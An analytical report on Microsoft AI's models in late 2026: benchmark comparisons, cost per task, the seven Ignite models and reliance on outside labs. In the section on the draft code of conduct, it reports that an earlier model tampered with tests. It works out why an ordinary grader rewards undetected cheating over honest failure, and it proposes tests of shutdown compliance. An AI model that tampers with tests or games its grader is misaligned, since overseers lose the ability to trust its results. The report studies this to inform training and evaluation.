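Most reasoning models now have adjustable effort settings, which control how much text they write before answering. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) reports scores for Claude Opus 5.5 at several settings. On PRBench, a test of finance and law, it scored 52.1% at low effort and 55.4% at extra-high effort, which cost about four times as much per task. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, which tests business operations, it scored 29.1% at low effort and 35.8% at maximum effort. The standard errors on that test were nearly four points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger. Noeri sells specialised models that compete with Opus 5.5, but that matters little when comparing two settings of the same model.

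A difference of three to seven points could easily decide whether one model has "passed" another. It is natural to compare the models either at their highest settings or at the same cost per answer. Comparing them at equal cost would better fit Nadella's slogan of "outcome per dollar".

The software around the model, called the harness, can matter even more. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on that test with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with the standard one, which works the same way for every developer's models. ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to explore unfamiliar games and work out their rules, so the score depends heavily on how the harness manages the model's memory and actions. The harness matters much less for a maths question with a short answer. The risk for Microsoft's comparison therefore depends on how many of its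 reasoning tests involve tools or many steps.

### Choosing the checkpoint

A long reinforcement-learning run produces many checkpoints, and their scores vary partly by chance. Suppose the chance variation has a standard deviation of half a point. If a developer tests 20 equally good checkpoints and reports the best score, that score will be about 0.9 points too high on average. Opus 4.8's score would not be inflated in this way if Microsoft tested it only once.

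The same effect applies when one model first overtakes another. If a noisy score is rising slowly towards a fixed threshold, the first measurement above the threshold is likely to be a lucky one, and the model's true ability may still be slightly below it. If the model keeps improving, later checkpoints will exceed the threshold by more and the error will stop mattering. By December, it may no longer have mattered for the comparison with Opus 4.8.

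More training could also change the result. If Microsoft AI is again training separate specialists and merging them, as it did for MAI-Thinking-1, a checkpoint that leads on reasoning may be a specialist that doesn't yet have the other skills it needs. Opus 4.8 is a finished product, so its scores already reflect any performance Anthropic gave up to make it useful and safe for the public.

### Reasoning tests and agentic work

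Reasoning is only part of what customers pay for. Artificial Analysis's index gives at least 55% of its weight to tests in which the model works as an agent, including long office projects, changes to real software and scientific research in a command-line environment. A developer's model could do very well on maths and science questions and still rank low on the index.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) present a benchmark of agentic work in eleven areas, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law and materials science. The best model scores only 12%. They chose areas where they expect advanced AI to earn the most money, so the result is more relevant to Microsoft's business than another maths competition would be.

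Microsoft's models are also uneven. MAI-Thinking-1 did much better in competition maths than in long command-line tasks. In November, Microsoft claimed that its coding model MAI Code 2 came close to Opus 5.5, but *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) points to a sharp drop on another coding test. Since performance can vary this much even within programming, a lead in an aggregate reasoning score is weak evidence of how well a model works as an agent.

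### What a steady rise shows

Most of these problems affect comparisons between companies. They matter less when Microsoft compares its model with an earlier checkpoint of the same model. If it keeps the questions, scoring weights, effort settings and harness fixed, a higher score must come from changes the training run made to the model.

A steady rise is therefore good evidence for the training method. It shows that the run is stable, which is what Microsoft built Rocket for, and that the model is still learning after weeks of training. If the tests are separate from the training tasks, it also shows that the learning carries over to new problems. A rise on MAI Base 2 like the one Microsoft AI reported in June would show that its recipe also works on a model nearly three times as large.

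The individual test scores would make this evidence stronger. If they all rise, the aggregate rises however the tests are weighted. But an aggregate can also rise while some scores fall. If maths rises by ten points and science falls by four, their average still rises by three. The number of tokens per answer also matters, because models often learn to write longer reasoning during reinforcement learning, and part of a rising score may come from using more computation on each question.

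The forecast about GPT-5.6 Sol allows a rough estimate of how far behind Microsoft's model could have been. Suppose the run had lasted ten weeks when Microsoft made the announcement, and would continue at the same pace for another four. That is log₂(14/10), or about 0.49 doublings of computation. If each doubling adds nine points, the model would gain about 4.4 points in those four weeks, so Microsoft could expect to pass GPT-5.6 Sol within a month only if its model was behind by less than that. The four-week gain would be larger if Microsoft added GPUs, and smaller if each doubling added fewer points.

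There are other reasons to find the claim believable. According to Suleyman, MAI Base 2 predicts text about as well as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, so Microsoft started reinforcement learning from a strong position. MiniMax says that M4, a model of similar size, set a new state of the art among open-weight models in coding, long agentic tasks and multimodal reasoning, and it credits large-scale reinforcement learning for those results. Microsoft also chose a fairly modest target, a six-month-old rival, when a less careful company might have looked for a test on which its model could beat Claude Fable 5.2.

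The model in training probably reasons at about the level of Opus 4.8. Showing that it is clearly better would require the component scores and the settings, and preferably a test by someone outside Microsoft.

### Safety tests and the draft code of conduct

ANI's article mentions no safety tests of the new model. The published tests of MAI-Thinking-1 can't substitute for such tests, because they covered an older, weaker model and didn't include structured tests of dangerous capabilities. Those become more important as reasoning improves, because a model that can solve harder problems in chemistry or computer security can also give more useful help to someone who wants to cause harm.

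Some of these tests may be premature. Microsoft AI's method for the previous model left most of the safety training until after the long reasoning run. Microsoft AI describes unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as defects to correct in the same reinforcement-learning loop, so that a model doesn't become safe by refusing everything. A checkpoint that hasn't been through that stage would probably do badly on tests of refusals, and its results would be a poor guide to the released product. Microsoft can test the model's capabilities during training, however, and has good reason to do so before it gives the model access to tools or gives many employees access to the model.

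In September 2026 Microsoft also published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on how its models should behave, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, so it did not shape the reinforcement learning that took the model past Opus 4.8. Microsoft planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

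The rule about failing a task is particularly relevant to reinforcement learning, because an ordinary grader rewards success. Suppose an honest failure scores 0 and a cheat that escapes detection scores 1. Let p be the probability that a cheat escapes, and c the penalty if the grader catches it. The average score for cheating is

p − (1 − p) × c

This is below zero only if c is greater than p / (1 − p). The penalty must therefore exceed 0.25 if the grader catches four cheats in five, 1 if it catches half, and 4 if it catches one in five. If detected cheats merely score zero, cheating still has a higher expected reward than honest failure whenever some cheats escape. To train a model to follow the code, Microsoft would need good detection as well as a written rule. It had already found with MAI-Thinking-1 that some ways of tampering with tests were hard to prevent.

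Microsoft could still apply the code to this model before releasing it, for example by fine-tuning it on transcripts of agents that stop when told to and adding penalties in a final round of reinforcement learning. That might be harder than including the rules from the start if months of training have already rewarded the model for finishing tasks by almost any means. Microsoft could also test the model against the draft now. It could interrupt the model halfway through a software task, or give it a task that it can complete only by breaking a stated restriction, and count how often it stops or obeys the restriction.

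## November and December 2026: how far Microsoft still relies on outside labs

When Microsoft announced Rocket, the model it was training was unfinished and couldn't yet replace an outside model in any product. But Microsoft was already selling other in-house models, including seven it had launched six days earlier, on 17 November, at its Ignite conference.

### The seven Ignite models

Microsoft AI promoted the new models mainly on price, saying in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) that customers want models cheap enough to run agents around the clock.

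| Model | Purpose | Microsoft AI's claim |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | debugging and changes across many files | 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's quality at about 40% of the price; 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's at 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | explaining code and making small fixes | matches GPT-6 Luna at 65% of the price and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 20% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | finding and fixing security flaws | beats GPT-6 Astra on one security test at under 2% of the cost per task |
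| MAI Image 2.7 | generating images | a number-one ranking |
| MAI Realtime 1 | spoken conversation | – |
| Decision 1.1 | quick choices, such as where to send a request | – |
| Transcription model | turning speech into text | – |

The last two rows are less certain than the others. gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) counts Decision 1.1 among the seven, and The Agile Brand Guide's *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (2026) mentions a transcription model. But Dotson's *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (2026) describes Decision 1.1 separately from the MAI family and reports that Microsoft built it on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. Microsoft can run Gemma without asking Google, but Google did the pre-training.

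Probably none of the seven is built on MAI Base 2. Microsoft finished pre-training that model in September and was still running reinforcement learning on it in November. The smaller coding model seems to come from a different line, since its predecessor has 138 billion parameters, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash Model Card* (2026), about a twentieth as many as MAI Base 2. MAI Code 2 is the most plausible exception, but Microsoft would have had at most about ten weeks to turn the new base model into a product.

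The coding models have the most detailed scores. Aleinikov gives MAI Code 2's results on each of the four tests that Microsoft averaged, as percentages:

| Test | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6 | 78.7 |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1 | 57.5 |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Average | 63.2 | 65.3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 64.1%. The three averages are close, but MAI Code 2 is far behind Opus 5.5 on SWE-Atlas, so "96% of the quality" is a poor guide to its performance on any particular kind of work. The Terminal-Bench result is a big improvement on MAI-Thinking-1's 46.0%, which was measured on an earlier version of the test.

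MAI Code 2 Flash did better against its own rivals, averaging 61% compared with 55.1% for GPT-6 Luna and 53.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Spcnet.it's *MAI Code 2* (2026).

All these scores come from Microsoft. TrustList's *MAI Code 2* found no independent test of the larger model, and Artificial Analysis had not listed it by 19 November. Microsoft ran its tests in the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, which is sensible for predicting how the model will do in Copilot but may favour a model that Microsoft tuned for that software. In a blind test, also run by Microsoft, 258 people preferred MAI Code 2's front-end designs to a rival's 64% of the time.

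### "Outcome per dollar is the frontier"

Nadella's phrase means that the leading developer is the one whose customers get the most finished work for their money, even if another developer has a more capable model. A simple version of this measure is

outcome per dollar = p / (T × c)

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, T is the number of tokens it uses, and c is the average cost of a token.

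In the post that Free Press Journal quotes, Nadella named three layers of this work: efficient pre-training (MAI Base 2), long RL climbs (Rocket) and token-efficient models (the seven from Ignite). The last two fit the formula easily, because reinforcement learning raises p and a token-efficient model lowers T.

Pre-training affects the cost per task less directly, because the developer pays for it once. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the roughly 14.6 million GPU-hours for MAI Base 2 would have cost about $44 million. That is 4.4 cents per task if the model handles a billion tasks, and less than half a cent if it handles ten billion. The greater benefit of efficient pre-training is probably that Microsoft can afford a better model, which succeeds more often.

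Customers have more reason to care about cost per task now that many pay by usage. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that between July and September the number of Copilot customers using credits under usage-based billing grew by more than 75%, and that credit use by GitHub's agentic features more than doubled.

The slogan is also useful marketing for Microsoft, since its released models are easier to defend on price than on capability. But SemiAnalysis' *The coding assistant breakdown* also argues that cost per task matters more than cost per token, because a model with expensive tokens may need fewer of them.

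### What one coding task costs

Suppose a coding task requires a model to read 400,000 tokens and write 40,000. At MAI Code 2's promotional prices, $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, it costs

0.4 × $0.50 + 0.04 × $2.50 = $0.30

Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20 per million, according to CloudZero's *Claude Opus 5 pricing*. With the same number of tokens, the task would cost

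0.4 × $4 + 0.04 × $20 = $2.40

These token counts are assumptions, but they give a cost for MAI Code 2 close to the average of $0.309 per task that Microsoft reported. Microsoft's figure for Opus 5.5 was $6.306, about 20 times as much. The difference in price per token explains a factor of eight, and the remaining factor of about 2.6 probably comes mostly from Opus using more tokens.

One reason may be that Microsoft tested the models at their maximum reasoning effort. Noeri's finance and law results for Opus 5.5 suggest that a customer who chose a lower setting might save a lot of money and lose little quality.

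Caching can also change the comparison. An agent often resends the same text at each step, and developers charge less for input they have already processed. Cached input for Opus 5.5 costs $0.20 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price. OpenAI's *Codex rate card* lists the same proportional discount for GPT-6.1 Sol. If 80% of the input in the example came from the cache, Opus would cost $1.18 instead of $2.40.

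DoiT, a cloud consultancy, recommends dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate, because cheap attempts are poor value if most of them fail. The table below does this with Microsoft's figures.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Average score | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2, promotional price | $0.31 | 63.2% | $0.49 |
| MAI Code 2, standard price | $0.62 | 63.2% | $0.98 |
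| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.76 | 64.1% | $1.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.31 | 65.3% | $9.66 |

The promotion ends on 17 May 2027, when MAI Code 2's prices double. If nothing else changes, its cost per attempt will rise from 41% to 81% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Most of the advertised saving against OpenAI therefore comes from a temporary discount, but the saving against Opus will remain large.

The formula also assumes that the customer can spot a failure at no cost and try again, but a programmer often has to find and fix the mistake. At the standard price, an attempt with MAI Code 2 costs $5.69 less than one with Opus, but it fails 2.1 percentage points more often. MAI Code 2 is therefore cheaper overall unless each failure costs more than about $270. On tasks like those in SWE-Atlas, where the gap is 14.4 points, the break-even point is about $40, assuming that an attempt costs the same as the average. An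 hour of a programmer's time can easily cost more than that, so Opus may be cheaper for such work.

### The models inside Copilot

OpenAI and Anthropic models still handled most of Copilot's traffic in July 2026, the latest month for which there is any public indication of the shares. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, summarises a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had begun to use MAI models for some features where they were cheaper or made it easier to keep data in a particular region.

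Microsoft had moved only a small share of its prompts to MAI models. Bloomberg's source spoke of "tens of thousands of prompts" in programs such as Excel and Outlook, according to *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026). Copilot processes many millions of prompts a week. If the first figure is also weekly, which Wheatley doesn't specify, MAI models were handling a few per cent at most. Their share may have grown a lot since then.

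Excel is a good example of how Microsoft can replace a larger outside model on a narrow job. In a June keynote, Microsoft said it had used reinforcement learning to adapt an MAI model to Excel tasks, with results comparable to GPT-5.4's. *Microsoft Build 2026* (Microsoft AI, 2026), the keynote transcript, claims that the model was up to ten times more efficient, though a footnote explains that this was a projection from public prices. The result is still relevant to Rocket because it suggests that Microsoft can benefit from reinforcement learning without having the best general model.

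GitHub Copilot lets programmers choose which model to use, and Microsoft gives its own models the widest distribution. GitHub (2026) lists MAI Code 2 Flash on every plan, including the free one, and MAI Code 2 on every paid plan from Pro upwards. GitHub turns both on for business customers unless an administrator has changed the settings.

But GitHub also keeps adding the latest outside models. It added OpenAI's two newest models on the same day as MAI Code 2, according to GitHub's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026). It had added Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the week before, though only for its more expensive plans. In July, it had added its first open-weight option, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code, which it hosts on Azure. Moonshot AI therefore can't switch Kimi off, although Microsoft would still depend on Moonshot AI for a better version.

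Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, also offers MAI models. Customers can use reinforcement learning to adapt supported models to their own data, while Microsoft runs the computing. Microsoft can therefore earn money from training and hosting whichever model a customer chooses.

### OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers

Microsoft is better protected against losing OpenAI's models than against losing Anthropic's. Its licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032 and includes their weights, so Microsoft could probably keep existing GPT models in Copilot even if the two companies fell out. The greater risk is that Microsoft won't have a good enough replacement when the licence ends.

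OpenAI also depends on Microsoft. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion between July and September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue of $92.3 billion. These payments give Microsoft some leverage, but they also tie its income to OpenAI's success. If MAI models took a large share of OpenAI's customers, Microsoft might benefit as a developer but earn less from hosting OpenAI.

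Microsoft's relationship with Anthropic looks more like an ordinary purchase, and it is unclear how much Microsoft pays. Anthropic can also affect the conditions of use. In GitHub Copilot, Claude Fable 5.2 requires data retention by default, and an administrator has to turn the model on before a company's programmers can use it. A strong in-house model would give Microsoft an alternative for customers who don't accept such conditions.

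How MAI models save Microsoft money therefore depends on which supplier's models they replace. Each task Microsoft moves from an Anthropic model to its own immediately reduces what it buys from Anthropic. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue on the products it resells, so the immediate saving from replacing an OpenAI model probably comes mainly from running a smaller or more efficient one.

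### Nvidia and Maia

Microsoft still relies on Nvidia to train its largest models, and its use of Nvidia chips has grown as it has become less dependent on outside AI labs. Pre-training MAI Base 2 took about twice as many of these chips as pre-training MAI-Base-1.

Microsoft's own Maia 200 chip is designed for inference. In June, Microsoft AI said that its models gained a further 1.4-fold improvement in performance per watt when they ran end to end on Maia 200. In November, Aleinikov reported a 1.7-fold improvement in tokens per watt. These gains can reduce the cost of a task and leave more electricity for other work. They don't show what share of Microsoft's AI runs on Maia, and their benefit depends on how many of the chips Microsoft can get.

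Maia could in principle also do much of the work in reinforcement learning, because generating rollouts is a form of inference. In the largest job for MAI-Thinking-1, 84% of the chips generated text. If Microsoft could move text generation to Maia, it would need far fewer Nvidia chips for a run of the same size.

But the generator and trainer would then run on different hardware, which could increase the numerical mismatch that Rocket is meant to limit. Preventing or correcting that mismatch across two kinds of chip would add work and risk to a run lasting months. Microsoft has not said that Rocket uses Maia.

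### Three ways to read the strategy

Microsoft AI's long-term aim is to be able to do without outside labs. MAI Base 2 is the best evidence that it can get there, because a company that only wanted to save money on routine prompts would hardly need a model with 2.8 trillion parameters or reinforcement-learning runs lasting months. Microsoft now has its own pre-training and post-training software, and says it did not distill another company's model. If the claim to have passed Opus 4.8 is right, losing outside models would set Microsoft back by perhaps six months to a year in reasoning but would not leave it without a competitive model, which would be a large change from 2025. Microsoft still has to turn the model into a product that works well on agentic tasks, and keep up as its rivals improve.

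Another explanation is that Microsoft wants bargaining power. A buyer with a usable alternative can refuse a price rise, even if it never switches completely. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) quotes Nadella describing models as "an input" on a July earnings call. This fits the explanation well, since a company normally wants several suppliers for an important input. Anthropic also cut the price of its Opus line by 20% in September, after charging the same price for four releases in a row, but it has many competitors and customers, so the cut is weak evidence of pressure from Microsoft.

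In his November post, Nadella said that Microsoft would remain open to other companies' models. Microsoft's hosting business would give it good reason to offer them even if MAI Base 2 became the best in the world, so his statement doesn't show that Microsoft's own models are inadequate.

The Microsoft models on sale in November are better described as a cheaper second tier below the best outside models. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) presents both as models for "everyday enterprise coding tasks". Microsoft says it has not yet tuned them for fundamental scientific research or for agents that work on one task for a very long time. Customers who need those abilities still have to choose an outside model, often on a more expensive plan.

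A second tier can take over most of the work while most of the spending still goes to outside labs. Suppose a company sends all its coding tasks to Opus 5.5, then moves 80% of them to MAI Code 2. At Microsoft's cost per task and the standard price, its average bill falls from $6.31 to $1.76 per task. Opus still accounts for $1.26 of that, or 72%, because each task costs so much more on Opus. To win that spending, Microsoft needs a model that customers trust with their hardest work, and it intends MAI Base 2 to fill that role.
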